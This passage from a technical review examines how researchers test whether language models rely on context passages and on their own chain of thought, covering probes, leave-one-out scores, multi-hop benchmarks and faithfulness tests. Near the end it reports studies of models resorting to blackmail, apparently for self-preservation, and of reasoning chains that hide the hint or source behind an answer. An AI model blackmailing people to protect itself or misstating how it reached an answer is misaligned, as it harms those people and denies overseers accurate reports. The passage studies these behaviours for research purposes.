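The paper's controls show this is part of the explanation. With an irrelevant paragraph, the probe classified 92% of remembered answers as "memory". When the irrelevant paragraph contained the answer's words, the probe's accuracy was only 72.4%. That is still well above chance, so the probe detects more than matching words. But what else it detects might be whether the paragraph answers the question, which is also different from whether the model used it. The 87.1% result rules out the simpler explanation that the probe only detects whether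 the model has memorized the fact.

A smaller problem is that the two kinds of passage differ in wording, enough that classifiers given only the text reached F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.68. Another is that the probe did badly on company facts (an F1 of 0.37 on Mistral-7B), which were almost absent from its training data.

Even a perfectly accurate probe would show only that the vectors contain information correlated with the source. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this for safety verdicts by finding a direction in the vectors that separated "safe" from "unsafe" and removing it. This eliminated most of the difference between the verdicts, which is much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy would be.

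### Leave-one-out as the standard for another method

Some researchers treat removal scores as the correct answer and judge methods based on internal computation against them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) this way. LRP works backwards from the model's output score, dividing it among the components that produced it until every input token has a share. This takes only one forward and one backward pass, so LRP could replace leave-one-out and use less compute if the two agreed.

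The main objection from You et al. is that LRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Their example multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. An LRP rule for multiplication splits the score equally between the two factors at each step. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

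Leave-one-out gives the same scores to two models that always behave alike. That is a good reason to use it for counterfactual dependence, since such models depend on their inputs in the same way, but a reason against using it for provenance, where a measure has to be sensitive to how the model computes its answer. Even a measure of provenance shouldn't depend on where the brackets go in a multiplication, though, so the objection to LRP still stands.

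You et al. also compared the methods on film reviews, using a BERT classifier. They calculated each method's correlation with leave-one-out, then deleted words in order of their scores, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. A bigger difference between the two results means the method is better at separating important words from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Separation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Separation, long reviews |
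| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats those weights as fixed. You et al. conclude from the short reviews that passing relevance through the weights is a major source of error. But both versions of LRP separate the words better than leave-one-out does, and on long reviews the separation is about twice as large. Long reviews probably repeat their verdict, which would give each repetition a small leave-one-out score. A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore reflect a weakness in leave-one-out itself. Leave-one-out gives identical scores to networks that compute the same function, but this alone can't justify using it as the reference,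 because Integrated Gradients has the same property and does worst in this comparison.

### Internal evidence from the same deletion

Agreement between removal scores and internal evidence means little if both come from the same deletion. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose ARC-JSD, which removes one sentence at a time. At each token of the response, it compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the sentence, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats per token, so one extremely improbable token can't dominate the total as it can with a log-probability gap. But like the absolute value of a gap, the divergence has no sign.

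To find the responsible components, ARC-JSD then converts each head's output into next-token probabilities and ranks the heads by how much these change when the top-ranked sentence is removed. This can show where the effects of a deletion appear, but it can't confirm that the method chose the right sentence. If redundancy has led ARC-JSD to rank an irrelevant sentence first, the analysis will trace the effects of removing that sentence. Li, Chen and colleagues also report that adjusting the heads they found reduced unsupported answers, which is better evidence that those heads matter.

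Kukreja and colleagues tested copying without deleting anything, by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and replacing only the information it took from one word. The copying heads' outputs shifted away from the original word and towards the replacement more than the control heads' outputs did. If two pages give the same date for the library, the same experiment could show which page a head copies from while both stay in the prompt. The researcher would then have to trace the copied date's effect on the answer, since other heads may supply the same date and later layers may cancel part of that head's contribution.

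## Removing evidence from multi-step problems

Some questions require a model to combine facts from several passages. One question in HotpotQA asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A paragraph about the film names the actress, Shirley Temple, and a paragraph about Temple says she was chief of protocol.

Suppose that deleting either paragraph makes "chief of protocol" much less probable. The two gaps show that the answer depends on both paragraphs, but they don't establish that the model identified Temple and then looked up her post, because a model can depend on both paragraphs without reasoning from one to the other.

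### Large gaps without reasoning, and small gaps with it

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model copies the answer. Only the paragraph about Temple contains the words "chief of protocol", so deleting it removes the text that a model would copy, whether or not the model had worked out who the actress was. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that in 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions, exactly one supporting paragraph contains the answer.

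A model can also answer a multi-step question by picking something of the right type, such as a county. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a model that was asked for the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace. It had a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, it replied "Unanswerable". Deleting the paragraph would probably produce a large log-probability gap, even though the model hadn't connected Dismore with Greenfield.

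A model can also get the right answer from a cue in the form of the text. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama-2-7B statements with made-up names, such as that A is a species in genus B and that genus B belongs to family C, and asked for A's family. Adding one unrelated chain of the same kind halved the probability of the right answer. The model gave the two families about the same probability, so it was apparently picking names that came at the end of a chain without using the question to choose between the chains.

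Suppose the right family has probability 0.40 when there are two chains, and deleting the statement that names it lowers that probability to 0.01. The gap is 3.69 nats, even though the model was only guessing between two families. Llama-2-7B is an old model without chat training, and it learned to ignore the extra chains after fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples, so current models may not share this weakness.

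The opposite error is also possible. A model can combine the two paragraphs about Temple and still show small gaps if another paragraph mentions her role in the film or the model remembers her career. Saturation can also hide a loss of support. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) points out that one prediction may draw on several routes at once, from simple word associations to real multi-step reasoning.

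Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, judged that only 27 of 100 HotpotQA questions of this type needed both steps. People who saw just one of the two supporting paragraphs scored 82 out of 100, compared with 87 for people who saw both. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, found that systems often answered the full question correctly but failed the simpler questions it contained.

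### Needed in principle, needed in practice

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, distinguish two senses in which an answer can need evidence. The evidence has *conceptual necessity* if the rest of the prompt is not sufficient to reach the answer. It has *behavioural necessity* for a model if that model answers correctly with the evidence but not without it.

If a model learned Temple's post in training, it may answer correctly without the two paragraphs, even though the reasoning requires them. Conversely, a third paragraph might identify the actress in a roundabout way that the model can't follow. The model would then fail without the film paragraph, even though the remaining paragraphs were enough to answer the question.

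To measure behavioural necessity, Tao and colleagues take the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. For each question, they delete the evidence for one step at a time and calculate the share of steps whose removal makes the model fail. The average of these shares is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). If a model needs one of two steps on one question and all three steps on another, its BNR is (1/2 + 1)/2, or 75%.

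They audited five benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. One was *MuSiQue* (2021), which chains single-step questions so that each answer appears in the next question, in an attempt to force connected reasoning. The last two benchmarks in the table add misleading chains of facts. All figures are percentages, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted | Accuracy, one step's evidence deleted | BNR |
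| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

On the three standard benchmarks, the models could do without about 73% to 83% of the annotated steps, and even with misleading chains they could do without more than half. The audit doesn't show whether they used memory, other passages or cues instead. It also doesn't show that they ignored the evidence when they had it.

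These percentages come from judging answers as right or wrong, not from log-probabilities, so removing many of the steps judged unnecessary may still have produced measurable gaps. Conversely, when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the BNR figures also come from a single run per condition, so some changes will be due to chance. Judging answers does have the advantage that a correct answer in different words still counts.

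### Making every step matter

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the questions so that models would need every step. In their illustration, the answer is the museum that displays a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The construction has three main parts:

1. Replace the people, works and places with invented ones, so that the model can't recall the answer.
2. Split some facts in two. Instead of saying that the manuscript *Winter Letters* is at Harbor Museum, the text can say that it is entry E7 in a catalogue and, separately, that E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
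3. Add complete chains that lead to wrong answers. Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which is at West Museum, so the model can't simply pick the only museum in the text.

On 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly with the full context. Deleting a supporting passage left only about 6% of the correct answers still correct, compared with 90% to 93% after deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text.

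In a smaller test on 73 questions, rewriting the evidence with invented names and split facts raised the BNR from 23% to 58%. Adding misleading chains raised it to 91%. Models can't recall invented names, so the 42% of steps they still didn't need after the rewriting probably reflect shortcuts such as picking the only museum.

A high BNR can also come from guessing. Suppose a model picks at random among five museums. It is right 20% of the time, both with the full context and after a deletion that leaves all five museums in the text. After the deletion, it fails 80% of the questions it first got right, so its BNR is 80% without any reasoning.

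Guessing can't explain most of the result on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions, because the models' accuracy is too high. It could explain more of the result on a long-document version that Tao and colleagues modelled on LongBench v2, where the three models had BNRs of 96.5% to 98.1% but answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly. Tao and colleagues state that BNR doesn't show whether a model used a step internally.

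### Depending on a document without answering its question

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) tested more directly whether a model that needs every document is reasoning step by step. The researchers kept only questions that their models couldn't answer when any supporting document was missing, and translated the documents into several languages. They then asked the intermediate questions separately, such as who played Corliss Archer.

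When the question and all the documents were in English, Gemma-3-27B failed only the first intermediate question in 7% of the two-step questions it got right. When at least one document was in a different language from the question, the rate ranged from 12% for English questions to 33% for Chinese ones.

Meng and colleagues also erased the documents' tokens and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The document needed for the intermediate question the model had failed still received at least a third of the total score. For English questions, its share was usually higher in these cases than when the model answered everything correctly. A removal score would therefore have suggested that the model was following the chain even when it couldn't state the intermediate result.

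Meng and colleagues think the model reasons in a way that separate questions don't reveal. It may find Temple internally without being able to name her on request. The film paragraph could also work as a cue that steers the model towards the paragraph about Temple. Or some failures in Chinese and Arabic may have been correct names in the wrong language, a common error on the full questions.

### Puzzles with a label fixed in advance

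In a Rosetta Stone puzzle, solvers work out the vocabulary and grammar of an unfamiliar language from sentences with English translations, then translate new sentences. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 such puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad and deleted one example from each. An example's Question Damage Score is the number of questions that need a word found only in that example. At least one example had a positive score in 46 of the 53 puzzles.

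One puzzle is about Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit. The third of its six examples translates *samano tathāgato hoti* as "The philosopher is enlightened". No other example contains *hoti* ("is"), so Majmudar and Filatova classify two of the eight questions as unanswerable without this example. One asks for the English of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the other for the Pali of "The meaning of the world is god".

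A careful solver could probably still answer both. The question in Pali contains *hoti*, and the puzzle separately lists the words for king, village and god. Another example shows that the ending *-assa* marks a possessor. That gives "king", "the village's god" and an unknown verb, for which "is" is the natural guess. The solver can then use *hoti* in the other translation.

Gemini 3 Flash answered seven of this puzzle's eight questions correctly (a score of 0.88) both before and after the deletion, so it must have got at least one of the two "unanswerable" questions right. It may have memorized the published solution, but the clue in the question is enough to explain the result.

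Across all 53 puzzles, the deletions changed the average scores only slightly. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong.

| Model | All examples | Random example deleted | Most damaging example deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 |

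Only Gemini's fall after the most damaging deletion was statistically significant. The average scores can't fall far, because each deletion damages only some of a puzzle's questions. In the Pali puzzle, for instance, getting both damaged questions wrong would lower the score by 0.25. With no examples, the models scored between 0.15 and 0.27, so they can answer some questions from memory, general knowledge of languages or clues in the questions.

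The instructions told the models to answer "N/A" when they couldn't solve a question. On the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 had no new abstentions, Gemini had two and Claude had 21. Claude's were split almost evenly between random and damaging deletions, so they weren't a reliable sign of missing evidence.

Majmudar and Filatova give more weight to 21 puzzles where Gemini labelled a shortened version unsolvable but then scored at least as well on it as on the original. It scored higher on seven of the shortened versions, and on one of these, a Cherokee puzzle, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. They find it hard to attribute these results to reasoning from the remaining examples, and suggest recall from training as one possible explanation.

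This is weak evidence of recall. The 21 include the Pali puzzle and one where Gemini scored zero both times, so its score could not drop. Each model also attempted each version only once, and deleting an example that Gemini had labeled unnecessary lowered its score by as much as 0.40. It is safer to conclude that models can often answer without the example that introduces a word. To learn more, researchers would need to examine the questions affected by the deletion, preferably using the log-probability of each correct answer.

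### Why an independent label helps

A small gap has many possible explanations. Researchers can rule some of them out by labeling each problem before the test according to whether the prompt will still contain a route to the answer once the evidence is removed. A small gap is no evidence of memory if another route remains, but if none does, a second passage can't explain it.

| After the deletion | The answer keeps its probability | The answer loses most of its probability |
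| --- | --- | --- |
| No route remains in the prompt | Memory or a lucky guess | Dependence on the deleted evidence, by reasoning or by a shortcut |
| Another route remains | The model may be using that route or memory | The model couldn't use the other route, or the deletion disrupted it |

The label doesn't come from the model's behaviour, so a model's results can also conflict with it. A gap alone can't be checked this way. But the check works only if the label is right, and the Pali puzzle shows that a rule based on whole words can miss a route. Checking labels by hand is slow but feasible for ordinary text. People checked 100 of the rebuilt MuSiQue questions and accepted 98.

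The top right cell of the table is ambiguous even when the label is correct. Deleting the paragraph about Temple removes every way to get "chief of protocol" from the text, so a model that only copies job titles and a model that reasons would both fail.

### Changing a premise and predicting the new answer

Replacing a fact can separate these cases if the researcher can predict the new answer. Yun and colleagues kept the questions from MuSiQue but rewrote the supporting paragraphs around invented facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer to 59.1% of the questions with the original paragraphs and 50.9% with the rewritten ones. Without any context, it got none of the new answers right, so it couldn't have been recalling them from memory.

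However, the new answer appears in one of the rewritten paragraphs, so a model could still copy it without following the chain. Adding misleading chains lowered Gemini's score further, which suggests that some of its correct answers relied on shortcuts.

A better test changes the link and leaves the possible answers alone. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes this kind of test for facts stored in a model's weights. If an edit replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse, even though the edit doesn't mention a spouse.

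The railway version of the library example, where the council history links the library to the station and the railway page dates the station to March 1931, can work the same way in a prompt. Now add a page saying that the post office opened in June 1934, and keep both date pages in every version of the prompt. The test has three versions:

1. Leave the council history as it is. The answer should be March 1931.
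2. Delete the sentence that links the library to the station. The model should no longer favour either date.
3. Say instead that the library opened in the same month as the post office. The answer should move to June 1934.

The table uses made-up probabilities to compare a model that follows the link with one that guesses between the dates. Each cell gives the probability of March 1931 first and that of June 1934 second.

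| Council history | Follows the link | Guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same month as the station | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| Link deleted | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| Same month as the post office | 0.02, 0.95 | 0.48, 0.48 |

For the model that follows the link, deleting the sentence gives a gap of only 0.68 nats, because a guess between two dates is still right about half the time. Changing the sentence distinguishes the two models far more clearly. For the model that follows the link, the log-probability of March 1931 minus that of June 1934 goes from +3.86 to −3.86, while for the guessing model it doesn't change. Deleting the railway page could still give the guessing model a gap of 3.87 nats, if its probability for March 1931 fell from 0.48 to 0.01.

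A model might still pass by matching words, picking the date near a phrase that also appears beside "library". To prevent this, the researcher could change the council history to say that the library opened exactly one year after the station. The answer would then be March 1932, which appears nowhere in the prompt. The researcher could also change the station's date, which should change the answer only when the text links the library to the station.

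The problems should use invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained made-up facts into a model's weights so that neither memorised answers nor shortcuts could explain its success. With real facts, a model might answer the original question from memory and follow the premises only after they change. The same difficulty limits value substitution as a test of provenance.

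If the answers change as predicted across many such questions, that is good evidence that the model uses the link to decide which date matters, and so reasons from the premises in at least a minimal sense. But this evidence doesn't show what procedure the model uses. Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on two-step chains and found that one layer fetched the linking name and the next used it to find the answer. Theorists had proposed a different procedure that gives the same correct answers, so Guo and colleagues had to look inside the network to tell which one it used.

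## Altering the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a text known as a chain of thought. By the time the model answers, these steps are part of its input, just like the retrieved passages. Researchers can therefore cut or damage them and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

gap(chain) = log p(A | Q, T) − log p(A | Q, T′)

Here A is the original answer, Q is the question, T is the chain the model wrote and T′ is the edited version.

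### Four ways to damage a chain

The standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

- **Early answering.** Cut the chain off after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
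- **Adding mistakes.** Replace one sentence with a version that contains an error, and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler.** Replace the whole chain with dots. This tests whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens to compute over.
- **Paraphrasing.** Reword the beginning and let the model finish. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

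Lanham and colleagues measured how often the model's answer changed, rather than the change in its log-probability. The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut or altered the chain of thought.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gained from the chain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
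| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, the model's answers often depended on the chain of thought even though the chain hardly improved them, so dependence does not measure usefulness. Filler text never raised accuracy, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the chain's benefit in this model. Paraphrasing the chain barely changed accuracy, which makes a code hidden in its wording an unlikely explanation too. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did.

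If a model gives the same answer after a researcher inserts a mistake into its reasoning, it may have either ignored the mistake or corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of someone who has five apples and buys three more. The researcher changes the three to a seven, so that the written total becomes 12. The model may continue with 8 without comment, point out the mistake and return to 8, or continue with 12. A test based only on the final answer can't distinguish the first two responses, even though the model has to take the altered sentence into account to correct it.

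### The same questions in eight languages

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, ran versions of all four tests with log-probabilities. They hypothesized that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer. To vary recall, they asked the same questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. As a proxy for how much of each language was in the models' training data, they used token counts from a large collection of web text, which contains about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba.

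The 1,347 questions came from MMLU and its professional translations. Questions in four subjects mainly require knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and questions in the other four mainly require reasoning (high-school mathematics, college mathematics, abstract algebra and formal logic). The models were Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

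Resck and colleagues edited each chain, put the original answer back after it and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The answer is only an option letter, so changes in wording can't inflate the gap as they can for a long response. The table shows how the average gap changes, in nats, with each tenfold increase in the text available in a language.

| Edit to the chain | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
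| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the first third | −0.08 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replace every character with a dot | −0.15 | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Replace one word with its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrase the first three quarters | −0.22 | −0.03 | −0.19 |

On knowledge questions, damaging the chain generally lowered the answer's log-probability more in languages with less text. For one-word mistakes, the slope predicts that the average gap is 1.3 nats larger in Yoruba than in English, close to the observed 1.2. The knowledge slope was statistically significant for every edit except the first, and the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions was significant for three of the four edits.

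Keeping only the first third of the chain produced a large difference, but most of it comes from reasoning questions, where the missing text mattered *more* in languages with plenty of data. The hypothesis predicts a change on the knowledge questions, so the result fits it less well than the size of the difference suggests.

### More answers, or larger drops?

An average gap can rise because more answers depend on the chain or because each of them depends on it more. Resck and colleagues separate the two:

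average gap ≈ share of answers with a gap above 0.01 × average gap among those answers

They call the share the rate and the average size the magnitude. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the rate rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba, while the magnitude showed no significant trend. A magnitude of 4 nats in both languages, for example, would give an average gap of 0.16 nats in English and 1.40 in Yoruba, close to the difference they observed. On reasoning questions, the rate was also higher in languages with less text, but the magnitude was smaller, so the average gap stayed about the same.

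Individual questions show the same contrast. Among knowledge questions with valid responses in both English and Yoruba, a one-word mistake changed only the Yoruba answer on 80 questions and only the English answer on 9. For reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40.

The models were also less confident in their answers in languages with less text. Across the eight languages, the correlation between average confidence and the average gap on knowledge questions was −0.97 for one-word mistakes. Within a single language, the correlation was about zero, so an unusually uncertain answer in English isn't a sign that the model relied on its reasoning. Confidence can't explain the difference between the two kinds of question, because it rose with the amount of text at almost the same rate for both.

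### When the median answer has a probability of 1.00

The median probability of the original answer was 1.00 to two decimals. When the probability starts this close to 1, the gap is just the surprisal of the answer after the edit. The gap also can't be much below zero, so it could hardly detect a chain of reasoning that was pushing the model away from its answer.

The threshold of 0.01 nats is stricter for answers that start with a higher probability. An answer that starts at 0.99999 has to fall to about 0.99 to count, which cuts its odds by a factor of about a thousand. An answer that starts at 0.93, the Yoruba average, only has to fall to 0.92, which cuts its odds by about 13%. Saturation may account for some of the rise from 4% to 35%, since 93% of English answers but only 63% of Yoruba answers had a probability above 0.99. It is less likely to explain why the rate rose about twice as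 steeply on knowledge questions as on reasoning questions, because confidence followed the same trend on both.

One reason for such certainty is that a chain usually ends by stating its conclusion. Lanham and colleagues give this as a reason not to paraphrase the whole chain, because the model would repeat the answer written there. They also regenerated everything after an inserted mistake. But Resck and colleagues kept the rest of the chain, so a model could often ignore a wrong word in the middle and copy the letter from the last line. The 96% of English knowledge answers that barely moved are therefore weak evidence of recall. Replacing the chain with dots avoids this problem because it removes the conclusion too.

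### Which results survive

The data for low-resource languages are limited. The models produced a valid reasoning chain and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, mainly because Aya and Llama rarely did so in Yoruba. Accuracy on the valid Yoruba responses was 31%, compared with 25% for guessing.

For one-word mistakes, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions stayed significant after Resck and colleagues controlled for the question, the length of the chain, the size of the edit or the model's confidence. Restricting the data was a harder test, and the table gives the difference in log-probability slopes for three such restrictions. A "cell" is one combination of model, subject and language.

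| Edit to the chain | All data | Correct answers only | Cells with at least 30 responses | Gemma and Qwen only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the first third | −0.31 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Replace with dots | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| One-word mistake | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Paraphrase | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Without the sparse cells, the difference nearly disappears for every edit. A few responses with very large drops may have produced much of the difference, since a single answer's log-probability can fall by up to 25 nats.

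The result for dots is more robust on other scales, which are less sensitive to such cases. Removing the sparse cells changes the difference only from −0.034 to −0.021 in plain probability, and from −0.026 to −0.021 in the share of answers that change. Across all three scales, the difference for dots was significant in 19 of 21 analyses. The other fairly robust result is the knowledge slope for one-word mistakes, which stayed negative in log-probability in every check and lost significance only among correct answers. Both results come from small models and only eight languages, and most of the spread in data comes from Swahili and Yoruba.

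### How a written step hides the evidence behind it

Written reasoning also complicates tests that remove evidence from the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A passage in the context gives the year of birth, but deleting that passage barely changes the score of the second sentence if the first stays in place. The first sentence *screens off* the passage, meaning that the passage adds almost no information about the age once that sentence is in the input. Similarly, "2021" was easy to predict once the response had given the library's opening year.

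A researcher can treat that first sentence in three ways. The probabilities of "34" below are made up.

| "He was born in 1990" | With the passage | Without it | Gap | What the gap answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held fixed | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | Does the model still need the passage after writing the year? |
| Deleted | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.40 | Does it need the passage if it has to give the age directly? |
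| Regenerated | 0.95 | 0.03 | 3.46 | Would it have reached this age if the passage had never been there? |

Regenerating the reasoning comes closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether an answer depended on a passage, but it is also the noisiest option. If the answer appears 3% of the time without the passage, a batch of 100 samples has about a 5% chance of never containing it, and then the gap can't be calculated. Scoring the earlier sentences as well is a precaution that takes less compute. The gap for the whole response is the sum of the gaps for its sentences, each conditional on the ones before, so the effect of the passage will appear at "1990".

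*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an input's influence can pass through the written reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, favouring a wrong option. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, the researchers picked a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first few sentences into a prompt that had no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer portions.

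The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was copied, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices in the chain. For instance, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. Deleting the hint while holding the finished chain fixed would miss most of this influence, because the chain already contains it.

### Resampling one step at a time

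Regeneration can also test single steps of the reasoning. An early-answering test may give a low score to an important step if the model needs to do further work before the step pays off. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare complete continuations instead:

1. Keep the chain up to the sentence in question, leave that sentence out, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Keep the sentence as well, and let the model finish another 100 times.
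3. Discard continuations from step 1 that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical.

They applied this to 20 reasoning chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a model working on mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When they forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects. When they resampled instead, the largest effects came from sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Once a plan is in place, the model often does the calculation anyway, so removing the calculation changes little.

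One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, at four digits for each 6, which wrongly counts the leading zero. The 13th sentence of its reasoning introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence didn't reveal the sentence's importance because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

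A removed idea may also reappear later in the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until it no longer does, and count the attempts. They studied scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about the model's own survival stopped reappearing after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

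The planning result is harder to interpret than the survival result. Keeping only chains that never return to a blackmail plan favors chains in which the model was probably going to do something else anyway, so some of the large effect comes from this selection. Such selection would tend to exaggerate effects, which makes the near-zero result for survival more convincing.

Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand, or taken from other chains, changed the models' decisions much less than sentences the model itself produced at that point. Models often ignored the inserted sentences or quickly overrode them. Tests that insert an artificial mistake may therefore underestimate how much an answer depends on the chain.

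### What a small effect can mean

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a reasoning step "decorative" if it has minimal causal effect on the answer, which it measures by slightly changing the numbers in the text and asking for an answer. A redundant step can also meet this definition. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes the weak results of changing single steps to redundancy, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. Its main experiments therefore keep a selected group of steps and remove everything else, to test whether the selected steps are sufficient.

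A step may also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer through the chain and found that it often jumps to a stable, high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that step shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

However, later steps can be useful even when the probability stays flat. Checking a sum, for example, changes the answer only if the sum was wrong. If the probability is already near 1, saturation could also hide any support that the check adds. The small loss from stopping early is better evidence that the later steps added little, because it suggests that late checks rarely corrected an answer on those tasks.

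Finally, the model may have worked out its answer without writing down the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that larger models did better mainly because they already favoured the right answer before the first written step. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without written steps.

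Asking for the answer without the chain of thought tests whether the model can answer without it. A model that can may still use the chain when it has one. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed an edited passage even when it could give the date without the passage.

### Depending on a text that leaves out the reason

A large effect is easier to interpret as dependence, but it doesn't show that the chain describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model recalls from training that the library dates to March 1931, but writes that the date comes from the council history. If it then copies "March 1931" from the chain into its answer, deleting the chain could produce a large gap even though the chain misstates where the model got the date.

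*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a more generous test of faithfulness. It replaces the chain with a single "..." and calls the chain faithful if the answer changes, even when the chain never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the model used the text, but it is too weak to establish faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

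*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often follow invalid written reasoning, and that this is more common on harder problems.

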